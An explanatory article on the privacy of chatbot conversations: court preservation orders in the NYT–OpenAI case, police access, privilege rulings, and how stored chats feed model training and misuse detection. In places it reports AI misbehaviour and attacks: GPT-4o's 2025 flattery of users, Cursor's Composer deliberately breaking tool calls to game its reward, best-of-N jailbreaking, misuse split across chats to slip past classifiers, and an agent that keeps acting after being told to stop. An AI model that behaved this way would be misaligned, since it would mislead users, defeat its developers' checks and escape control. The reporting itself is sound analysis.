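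The same reasoning applies at home. If Tom borrows the laptop tonight, he can still find the letter the woman wrote yesterday unless she has deleted it, because a 30-day timer won't have removed it yet.

If she wants to keep the letter, she can also lock the chat in ChatGPT. Locking does not disable a link she has already shared, so she would have to delete the link separately.

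## Can courts and police get deleted chats?

Courts and police can get a deleted chat from the provider only if it still has a copy when they ask. But a judge can order a provider to stop erasing chats. Under such an order, OpenAI had to keep chats for more than four months in 2025 that ChatGPT users believed they had deleted.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using millions of its articles without permission to build AI products. Other news organisations and a group of authors brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan is now hearing the cases together. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

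Users' chats became evidence because the newspapers say ChatGPT also reproduces their articles in its answers. In January 2025 they asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, to make OpenAI preserve its output logs, the records of what ChatGPT wrote to users. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, she at first refused to make OpenAI keep all the logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats of people who wanted them deleted.

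The newspapers asked again, and on May 13 Wang ordered OpenAI to set aside and keep, from then on, every output log it would normally have erased. OpenAI asked her to reconsider. Three days later she declined in an *Order* (Wang, 2025), explaining that she had imagined a user who found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, then heard about the lawsuit and deleted everything. If many users did this, the remaining chats would make copying look rarer than it was.

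OpenAI replied that the deleted chats would add little to the tens of billions of conversations it already had, and that the newspapers were guessing about what those chats contained. In its objection of June 3, 2025, OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. District Judge Sidney Stein, who hears appeals from Wang's orders, rejected the objection on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

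Some users probably did delete chats because of copyright, but in surveys people cite embarrassment and relatives who share their phone, and they rarely mention copyright. A random sample of deleted chats would have been enough to show whether they differed from the rest. Judge Wang later ordered a sampling exercise, but the results are blacked out in the newspapers' public account.

The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and to developers who used OpenAI's API without a zero data retention contract, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or to Edu, the version for universities. Customers with zero data retention were not affected because OpenAI had none of their data to keep.

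For everyone else, a deleted chat still disappeared from the screen, but OpenAI moved the copy to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. A few users tried to join the case to object, but the court refused because they were not parties to it, according to *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users’ deleted chats*.

OpenAI's general duty to keep deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. The two sides had agreed to this, and Wang approved it on October 9 in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI could resume deleting new chats, but it had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly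 90 web domains that the newspapers had named, most of them obscure news sites.

OpenAI says the data it still holds runs from April to September 2025. The range probably starts in April because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so one deleted in mid-April could still have been in its systems on May 13. If the woman had been in Ohio when she wrote and deleted her letter to Tom in June 2025, OpenAI would probably still have a copy, but if she had been in Leeds, OpenAI would have been free to erase the letter.

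### Twenty million chats

The newspapers also asked for chats that nobody had deleted. They first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise accounts, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

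OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, arguing in its appeal of November 24, 2025 that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the newspapers' claims. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats. But the newspapers also needed the irrelevant chats to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. In a letter of November 12, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern "simply a pretext".

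The privacy concern had some substance. In a letter two days later, OpenAI explained that its de-identification was not designed to remove private details that don't directly identify someone, such as medical or financial information. For example, the letter to Tom could still describe the diagnosis and the family quarrel after every name was removed.

Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). That test is lenient, so he might have decided differently himself. The court relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting what the newspapers may do with the material. Stein rejected OpenAI's comparison to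 a wiretap case, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) describes. People whose phones are tapped don't know they are being recorded, whereas ChatGPT users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations, according to the ruling, quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026). But they had disclosed them to OpenAI, and few can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them.

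A regular user's chance of being in the sample is higher than the chance for any single conversation. Nobody has published the exact size of the pool. If it held 40 billion conversations, the sample would include one in every 2,000, and someone with 1,000 conversations would have about a 39% chance that at least one was in it.

OpenAI first handed over de-identified chats in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called this version "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less redacted one in January 2026. The first version had removed too much for the newspapers to study, so the people in the sample ended up with less protection.

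In another copyright suit, Anthropic was willing to hand over five million conversations, and OpenAI complained that Wang had relied on this. Matthew Sag, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, "absolutely" expects similar demands in lawsuits over harm to chatbot users. He also warned against over-dramatising such demands, since the plaintiffs analyse the chats and don't publish them.

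### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The day after Stein's ruling, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reported that the newspapers now also wanted OpenAI to retrieve and share deleted chats, possibly millions of them. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI had to de-identify these as well.

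On July 9, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for destroying and concealing evidence. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the Times sued, and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. Their main example is the sample of 20 million chats. More than a million of the chats selected for it, about 5%, were gone by the time OpenAI produced the sample, so it had to substitute others.

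The newspapers also say that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the preservation order. That can't be literally true, because they signed an agreement referring to the data tables OpenAI created in response to the order. But OpenAI could have created those tables and still lost chats it should have kept. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the newspapers of trying to "rewrite history". The court does not appear to have ruled on the newspapers' request for sanctions. The main question of fair use was also still undecided on November 2, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

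If the newspapers are right, some deleted chats disappeared while OpenAI was telling the public that it had to keep them. Users cannot find out whether theirs were among them.

OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days has an exception for data it must keep for legal reasons, so it didn't break its terms by obeying the court. Most people who pressed delete in the summer of 2025 had probably never read that exception, and no setting would have changed the outcome, because the order covered even temporary chats. A provider can keep its promise to delete chats only if the law allows it, so the only customers fully protected were those whose chats OpenAI had never stored.

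The European exclusion shows that a court can exempt some users. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A provider that can do this has a better chance of persuading a judge to accept a narrow order.

### When the duty to keep data begins

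In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material that the other side has or controls. A company can lawfully delete chats every 30 days for years, because the duty to preserve relevant material starts only when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit. From then on, the party must suspend routine deletion of that material, which lawyers call a litigation hold.

The outcome therefore depends on timing. Suppose the woman deletes her letter on June 1 and the provider erases its main copy by July 1. If a demand arrives on June 15, the provider may still have the letter. By July 15, it will have the letter only if it survives in a backup or another longer-lived copy, such as a chat that a safety system flagged. If a preservation order was already in force on June 1, the provider has to keep the letter however short its normal retention period is.

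Short automatic deletion thus protects people against future legal demands. If a service stores chats for five years, a lawyer can request a four-year-old chat next year, but a service that erases chats after 30 days can supply only about the last month. Even in the Times case, most chats that people had deleted before mid-April 2025 could no longer be recovered when Wang issued her order.

It is harder to say how far the duty to preserve evidence extends when millions of people outside the lawsuit wrote that evidence. The newspapers argue that OpenAI should have stopped deleting relevant logs in December 2023, when the Times sued. Taken to its limit, that argument would let anyone with a plausible claim about a chatbot's answers suspend deletion for every user, possibly for years. Wang's first refusal and the later agreement suggest that judges see the problem, but the order was in force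 for more than four months in between.

### How police obtain chats

Police usually need a warrant to get the text of stored messages from a US provider. A judge issues one only if there is probable cause that the messages contain evidence of a crime. A subpoena, which police can often get without a judge's approval, is enough for basic account details such as a name, a payment record or the internet addresses someone used. These rules come from the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Congress wrote it with services like email in mind, so lawyers can argue about how well it fits chatbots. But OpenAI's published policy for police requests makes the same distinction between messages and account details.

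The act also lets police require a provider to keep an account's existing records for 90 days before they have a warrant, and they can extend this for another 90. No judge has to approve the request. If a user deleted a chat last week, the request can stop the provider from erasing it after 30 days, but it can't bring back a chat that the provider has already erased.

Published counts of government requests were small in the early years. In the second half of 2024, when ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data and handed over information on 132 accounts, according to an October 2025 Forbes report. The numbers have very likely risen since, as investigators have learned to look for chats. The same report described what it called the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data. Investigators believed the suspect was running child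 abuse sites. He had told an undercover agent about prompts he had typed into ChatGPT, and investigators used the warrant to request details of the account behind them from OpenAI.

Prosecutors also used chats in their case against Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom they charged in October 2025 with starting the fire that became the deadly Palisades fire in Los Angeles. They cited a question to ChatGPT about whether someone is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire, along with an earlier request for a picture of people fleeing a burning city. He pleaded not guilty. Out of context, such chats can look damning even though the person who wrote them may have had an innocent reason.

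Police can also search a phone directly instead of going through the provider. In a 2025 vandalism case at Missouri State University, officers found a ChatGPT conversation on a student's phone in which he appeared to confess to smashing cars and asked whether he would be caught. Deletion is more likely to work here because the app stops showing the chat at once, although forensic tools can sometimes recover traces from a device.

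OpenAI says it can use the chats it set aside for the Times case only to meet legal obligations, but a valid warrant creates such an obligation. Police who knew what to ask for might therefore be able to get a chat that a user deleted in 2025, although no such case seems to be public.

### Are chats with an AI privileged?

Attorney-client privilege lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of evidence. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal fraud case in New York, that this privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude.

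Bradley Heppner, a former company chairman, had lawyers and knew he was under investigation when he used Claude to work through his possible defence. His lawyers had not told him to do this, but he later gave them the results. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. Judge Rakoff held that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on chats and disclose them to the authorities. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

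Heppner also relied on the work-product rule, which protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected this argument because Heppner had used the chatbot on his own initiative, but left open that the answer might differ if a lawyer had told a client to use it. The chatbot might then resemble an assistant working for the lawyer.

A magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result that same month. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case, the plaintiff was representing herself and had used ChatGPT to prepare. Judge Anthony Patti refused to make her hand over the material. Work-product protection normally ends when someone reveals their work to an opponent, and he reasoned that using ChatGPT, which he treated as a tool, did not do that.

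Both rulings can be right on their facts, because Warner represented herself and Heppner did not. But they differ on how typing something into a chatbot affects its confidentiality, and other courts don't have to follow either. Someone preparing for a lawsuit should assume that the other side may read the chats, unless a lawyer has arranged otherwise. Deletion by Anthropic would not have helped Heppner, because the agents took his own copies.

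Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a broader protection in June 2025, during the fight over the preservation order. He called it "AI privilege" and thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for ‘AI privilege’ as OpenAI clarifies court order*. People do use chatbots this way, and some would hold back if they thought a court might read the conversation. Many of them can't afford a lawyer or doctor, with whom their conversations would be legally protected.

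However, a lawyer or doctor owes duties to the person confiding in them and can lose the right to practise for breaking those duties. A chatbot provider may train on the same kind of conversation or use it to choose ads. A broad privilege could also help the provider by keeping chats out of lawsuits over what its product did. If lawmakers want a privilege, it would make more sense to give it to the user, who could waive it, and to limit it to matters such as health and legal advice. They should also limit what the provider may do with the chats.

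### Deleting chats once a lawsuit is likely

The duty to preserve evidence applies to individuals as well as companies. Someone who expects a lawsuit and deletes relevant chats may harm their case more than the chats would have. Under Rule 37(e) of the US federal civil rules, a judge can act if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence and nobody can recover or replace it. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or even decide the case against them. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime.

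A Facebook case from before AI chatbots shows how expensive deleting evidence can be. Isaiah Lester sued a concrete company in Virginia after one of its trucks killed his wife. His lawyer told him to clean up his Facebook page, and he deleted 16 photographs that might have made him look less bereaved. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $542,000 and Lester $180,000 towards the company's legal costs, although experts had recovered the pictures.

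Letting chats delete automatically during a lawsuit can be as bad as deleting them by hand. Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless employees turned the history on, and Google still left that choice to them after Epic Games sued it over its app store. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve the chats and told the jury it could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google. Epic won the case. A judge in *Javo Beverage Co. Inc. v. California Extraction Ventures Inc* (2020) had likewise held that both sides had to preserve deleted and short-lived data.

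OpenAI has in turn accused the Times of deleting evidence of its staff's use of OpenAI's models. Most users will never face such a dispute, and deleting old chats is lawful when no lawsuit or investigation is expected. But if the quarrel between the woman and Tom turned into a legal fight over their mother's care, she would have to keep the letter, and probably also the chat with its angrier drafts. She would need to turn off any automatic deletion that might remove them and stop using temporary chats for the subject. Tom's lawyer might still not see the chat, because her lawyer could argue that it is irrelevant or protected.

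## How much does model improvement depend on stored chats?

Chats help providers improve their models, but the public evidence is much stronger for training on some recent chats than for storing most chats for years. The published gains come from tens of thousands of conversations, while ChatGPT receives billions of messages a week. Long storage has uses too, but no public experiment has measured how much it improves models.

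### How a chat becomes training data

Providers describe their training pipelines only in outline, but researchers who train models on public chats publish theirs in detail. The steps are similar, though the order varies. Suppose the chatbot's first draft of the letter to Tom reads like a solicitor's demand, and the woman replies that it is too harsh and Tom will stop reading after the first line.

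The provider first selects chats, leaving out temporary ones and those of people who refused training, unless those people have sent feedback. It can then look for exchanges that went badly or unusually well. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 conversations from WildChat, the public collection of chats, for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, or dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. About 12.8% of the conversations contained such signs. The woman's complaint would count as dissatisfaction.

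The provider also tries to remove identifiers. Anthropic, for example, uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Such a tool could replace Tom's name with a placeholder without making the chat less useful for training. But judging the draft requires knowing about the illness and the quarrel, so a tool that removed those details too would leave little to learn from.

Then a person or a model labels the chat. Google's reviewers judge the answer and suggest a better one. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what each dissatisfied user wanted and write a new answer to match. They paired each rejected answer with its replacement, producing 20,281 preference pairs, which show a model a worse and a better reply to the same request.

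Some of these examples are poor because users can be wrong or ask for something harmful. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) discarded rewritten answers that a scoring model rated below the originals, along with other low-quality examples. Training on the filtered data raised results on standard tests by 17.7 points, compared with 3.3 points without the filter.

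Developers can use the finished examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the better answer, or for preference training, in which it learns to make the better answer more likely than the worse one. They can also use them in reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers and becomes more likely to write those that earn a high reward (a score for qualities such as accuracy, safety or whether users like the answer). Labelled chats can also train safety filters, which are separate models that detect dangerous requests. Google lists another use, learning which of its models should handle a particular question.

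### Ratings, corrections and silence

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback because the user deliberately rates the answer. Implicit feedback comes from what the user does next, such as rephrasing the question, correcting a mistake or leaving.

Implicit feedback is common. Jin and colleagues used a model to classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 27% were attempts to get a better answer by adding a correction or detail, 5% repeated the request without adding anything, and only 1% expressed praise. After the fifth message in a conversation, 83% were attempts to get a better answer.

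Feedback in chats is harder to interpret than to collect. If a user closes the chat after the second draft of a letter, she may have sent it or given up. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message in 108 conversations by hand and then tested whether GPT-4o-mini could identify the feedback. The model found 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

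Some feedback also applies only to the person who gave it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, the model should not start giving everyone vegan recipes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to classify feedback, and it marked 47.9% as feedback that should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question.

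### What providers say they gain

Anthropic explained its decision to train on consumer chats in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 28, 2025). It said the chats would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and would improve later Claude models' coding, analysis and reasoning. OpenAI similarly argues that training on users' content makes its models more accurate and safer.

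These reasons are plausible, because developers can write test questions themselves but can't easily guess how a tired carer phrases a request or which details she leaves out. Neither company has published figures for how much consumer chats improved its chatbot.

### Do models improve when they train on chats?

Smaller research models have improved when trained on data from stored chats. Shi and colleagues trained three open models on pairs of answers built from user chats. One of them, Phi 3, raised its win rate from 24.3% to 34.9%, after a correction for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judges which of two answers is better.

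About three-quarters of that gain did not require chats. Shi and colleagues also trained Phi 3 on a similar number of prompts from existing instruction datasets, with GPT-4 writing the answers and choosing the better ones, and the win rate rose to 32.5%. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better in the same comparison when trained without chats. Chats had a clearer advantage on a test built from real users' complaints, where the Llama 3 model trained on chats won 45.5% of comparisons with the one trained without them and lost 38.8%.

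Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how much users' feedback improves a model beyond training on their questions alone. They trained a model with eight billion parameters and had another model compare its answers with ChatGPT's original answers in conversations not used for training. The model's answers won 32.5% of the time before training, 46.3% after training on answers rewritten without the user's feedback, and 52.0% after training on answers rewritten with it, so the feedback added 5.7 percentage points. Both versions trained on real users' questions, so the test could not show whether invented questions would have worked as well.

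In tests, knowing each user's history improved how well answers suited that person, from 52.7% to 61.0%, but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2 (77.9% against 77.0%). A long personal history therefore seems useful mainly to the person it belongs to, who could choose to keep it for that reason.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needed neither ratings nor new answers. Their method depends on the fact that a model often does better once it has seen the user's complaint. They showed the model the user's next message and measured how this changed the probability of each word in the original answer:

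A = log [ P(word, given the chat and the next message) / P(word, given the chat alone) ]

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. With the complaint added to its input, the model gives the extra words a much lower probability. If a word's probability falls from 50% to 5%, A (the natural log of the new probability divided by the old) is about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely next time.

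Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 exchanges, raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.3% to 51.9% and slightly improved its results on tests of knowledge, coding and following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2 (37.9% to 46.1%) but got worse at hard technical questions (9.0% to 7.8%). The chats were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so old conversations with other models still had some value for newer ones.

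The best evidence from a live product comes from Cursor, a code editor with its own AI models. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for a suggestion is

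0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before.

This method works properly only with reactions to the current model's own suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version and collects reactions to it for the next training step, all within two hours. Tab handles about 400 million requests a day, so each step can draw on at most about 33 million requests.

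Cursor later did something similar with Composer, its coding agent, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but a company that can repeat them several times a month would soon have a much better product. They also depend on a clear signal, which Cursor has because a programmer either keeps the code or removes it, while a chatbot gets no such signal about whether Tom agreed to pay.

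### When users' feedback misleads

Liu and colleagues found that training on users' complaints can make a model worse. For each version of their experiment, they had GPT-4o-mini write better answers for 20,000 conversations and trained two small models on those answers. When the new answers to WildChat conversations took account of users' complaints, Vicuna-7B's score rose from 6.09 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but fell from 26.0 to 23.4 on the harder WildBench. Training on new answers to randomly chosen chats, ignoring complaints, raised its WildBench score to 28.7. Most of the benefit on WildBench apparently came from copying a stronger model.

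Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such studies underrate feedback because the AI judges miss the problems it fixes. They asked models to improve 1,000 answers that real users had criticised. A large model resolved the complaint in 70% of cases without seeing it and 89% after seeing it. For a small model, the rates were 26% and 53%. In cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the problem, a strong model acting as judge preferred that version only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

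That is a serious problem for studies that use AI judges, including most of those here. Another AI judge decided whether a complaint had been resolved, and it agreed poorly with human annotators on real chats (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better (0.81) on answers where the researchers had inserted known errors, and feedback helped there too. The researchers tested whether feedback improves one answer, which is easier than training a model to do better on the next question. Their study is good evidence that complaints contain useful information, but Liu and colleagues' result on training is still a reason for caution.

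Praise is riskier to learn from than complaints. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, so the ratings may have caused only part of the problem. Small trials before the release missed the flattery because the users in them liked the new model.

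Cursor's models also learned to exploit their rewards. Cursor at first left failed tool calls out of training, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by deliberately making a broken call when it was likely to fail the task.

User complaints therefore help a developer find answers that went wrong, but they are a poor guide to what the model should aim for. A developer can look for failures in a sample of chats, so it doesn't need to store all of them for this purpose. OpenAI noticed the flattery within about two days of release, from early usage, user feedback and other internal signals. It needed recent data to do that, because the previous year's chats would not have contained the problem.

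### How many chats does a provider need?

How many chats a provider needs and how long it must keep each one are separate questions. Providers often justify both the amount and the retention time with the same general claim that chats improve models.

ChatGPT users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to the software company Panto, which cites a paper backed by OpenAI. That is about 26 messages for each of 700 million weekly users, and 1% of the total is 180 million messages. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer message count, but ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to the Russian news report *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (ПРАЙМ, 2026). At the 2025 rate per person, they would send about 31 billion messages a week, 1% of which is about 310 million. The rate has probably changed.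 OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined.

Even the older figure is ample. If 27% of those 180 million messages contained feedback, as in WildChat, the provider would have about 48 million messages with feedback a week. If only a tenth of those were usable, each week it would still get nearly a hundred times the 50,000 exchanges that Kleine Buening and colleagues used. A leading commercial model may need far more data than a small research model, and no provider has published how the benefit grows with the number of chats. But a provider that needs more can sample a larger share of chats without keeping each one longer.

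The usual reply is that rare cases matter most. A chatbot may handle ordinary letters well and fail with an unusual drug interaction or a language few people use. Suppose a developer wants k examples of a problem that occurs in a fraction r of messages, and samples a share s of the M messages sent each week. Collecting them takes

weeks = k / (r × s × M)

The table uses 18 billion messages a week and a target of 1,000 examples.

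| How often the problem occurs | Time needed with a 1% sample | Time needed with all messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 messages | 9 hours | 6 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 6 weeks | 9 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 years | 6 weeks |

The objection is right that a 1% sample is too small for very rare problems, but the developer can solve this by searching more of the new messages. Once it has found the 1,000 examples, it doesn't need to keep the other 108 billion messages it searched over those six weeks.

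How a provider draws the sample also matters to users. If it picks 1% of conversations at random, a typical user has about a 99.5% chance of having at least one in the sample within a year, assuming 26 messages a week and about 2.5 messages per conversation, as in WildChat. If it picks 1% of users, 99% of people are left out, but it may collect everything the others write. Diversity among users helps. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 people than with the same amount from 10. A 1% sample of 700 million users would still include 7 million people, so it would not lack variety.

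### Would volunteers be enough?

If a provider needs so few chats, it could ask for volunteers, but volunteers may differ from everyone else. The research collections suggest that they do. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare chatbots, while WildChat comes from people who wanted free access. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that earned praise were the best-written ones in WildChat but the worst-written in LMSYS, where many users were trying to get a model to break its rules. A developer who treated praise in LMSYS as a sign of quality would have drawn a conclusion that does not hold in WildChat.

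More data doesn't remove this kind of bias, since a hundred million chats from programmers still contain few letters about elderly parents. Weighting the chats can help. If programmers make up 30% of volunteers but 10% of all users, each programmer's chat should get a third of the weight it would otherwise have. The provider would need to know the mix of all users, which it can estimate without keeping everyone's text. Weighting can't replace kinds of chat that no volunteer shares, and people may well hold back the most private ones.

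Training by default has a similar gap, because it misses people who opt out or use temporary chats. Longer storage also seems unlikely to help, since keeping volunteers' chats for five years doesn't make the volunteers more typical. A provider worried about bias would do better to recruit the kinds of people missing from its data, perhaps by paying them, and to have experts write examples for subjects that few people will share chats about.

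### What long storage adds

In its August 2025 announcement, Anthropic said its five-year retention period would better support model development and safety improvements. In the accompanying Q&A, it added that models released at the time had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that models trained on similar data would behave more alike, making upgrades smoother.

A team that chooses its data early in a project may need it again near the end, which supports storing chats for longer than 30 days. But a development cycle of 18 to 24 months would explain storage for about two years, and five years covers two or three cycles. Anthropic has not explained publicly why it needs to keep chats that long.

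Old chats are most clearly useful for repeated experiments. Shi, Jin, Liu, Kleine Buening and their colleagues all trained on WildChat between 2024 and 2026, so each group could try a new method on conversations that earlier groups had already studied. They could not have done this if the collection had been deleted after 30 days. However, a provider could keep a fixed archive like this for research, with its users' agreement, and delete other chats.

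Stored chats also let a provider rebuild a faulty dataset. If the provider discovers that its model labelled sarcasm as praise, or that its identifier filter missed phone numbers, it can process the original chats again. Without them, it would have to discard the dataset and collect new chats, which might take a week or two at ChatGPT's scale. This seems a small loss unless the chats came from an event that will not be repeated, such as the start of a pandemic.

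A better reason to store chats is to compare them over time. A developer may want to know whether people complain about medical answers less than they did two years ago. Weekly counts would show this without stored chats, but only if someone had thought to count those complaints from the start. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before the April 2025 release. To find out afterwards when flattery began, it would have needed either the old answers or the old models, which it could rerun on a fixed set of questions. Rerunning the models would show how they behaved, but not how users reacted.

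Old feedback also becomes less useful as models change. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) puts this formally. If X is the conversation, A the answer the user saw and Y the reaction, then in general

P(Y given X and A) ≠ P(Y given X and A′)

for a different answer A′. The woman's complaint was about a harsh draft. It can't tell a developer whether she would have liked the gentler one that a newer model writes, so a fixed log of reactions can't score new answers without bias. Her original request is still useful, because a new model can answer it again.

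### What deletion costs the provider

User deletions only slightly reduce the volume of chats available to a provider. In Malki and colleagues' British survey, 31% of people had deleted their history at least once. Even if that share of ChatGPT users had deleted every chat before the provider could use it, which is a great exaggeration, about 12 billion messages a week would still have remained in 2025. Anthropic already promises not to train future models on deleted chats, which suggests that it can manage without them.

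Deletion skews the kinds of chat left for training, because people are more likely to delete what embarrasses or distresses them. The remaining chats would include fewer conversations about grief, illness or abuse, where bad answers do the most harm. OpenAI says that one of its main lessons from the flattery episode was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Developers can fill part of the gap with volunteers, clinicians and simulated conversations. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues used simulated users who pointed out errors in maths solutions, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But someone in distress is much harder to simulate than someone checking a calculation.

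Automatic deletion after 30 days leaves time for a first round of training. At the July 2025 rate, ChatGPT would still hold about 77 billion messages at any moment. But the provider could not return to older chats to study a new question, unless users had agreed to let it keep some.

Model improvement loses the most when users refuse to allow training, because the provider can't train on their chats even on the day they write them. If most people refused, the provider would depend on volunteers, whose chats would be a biased sample.

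Nobody has published the experiment that would settle how much long-term storage helps improve models. A provider could train the same model on equal numbers of chats from the last 30 days, the last 18 months and the last five years, then have people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Providers have the data and computers for this. The published studies use models of up to about eight billion parameters and mostly rely on benchmarks with AI judges. Cursor's tests involve real users, but they compare new versions of a coding tool with old ones, not fresh data with stored data.

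## Does preventing misuse require keeping chats?

Catching some kinds of misuse requires a record of earlier requests, because each request looks harmless by itself. But Anthropic's rule for its most capable models sets the retention period at about 30 days, although chats can stay in an ordinary account for years. Some business customers can now keep the record themselves. People harmed by a chatbot may need their chats for much longer than 30 days.

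### Misuse that a single message doesn't reveal

Providers' safety filters, also called classifiers, can check each request and answer as it arrives and block it without storing anything.

Suppose someone wants to break into a company's network. A misuse classifier would probably flag a request for the whole attack, so they ask for help with a server's error message in one chat, a small script in another and a summary of some files in a third. System administrators ask for such things every day, so a system is unlikely to detect the misuse unless it can analyze all three requests together.

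Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A classifier with no record of the earlier attempts treats each variation as new. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the examples of attackers who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. It also includes a risk in which the user does nothing wrong but an AI agent keeps acting after being told to stop.

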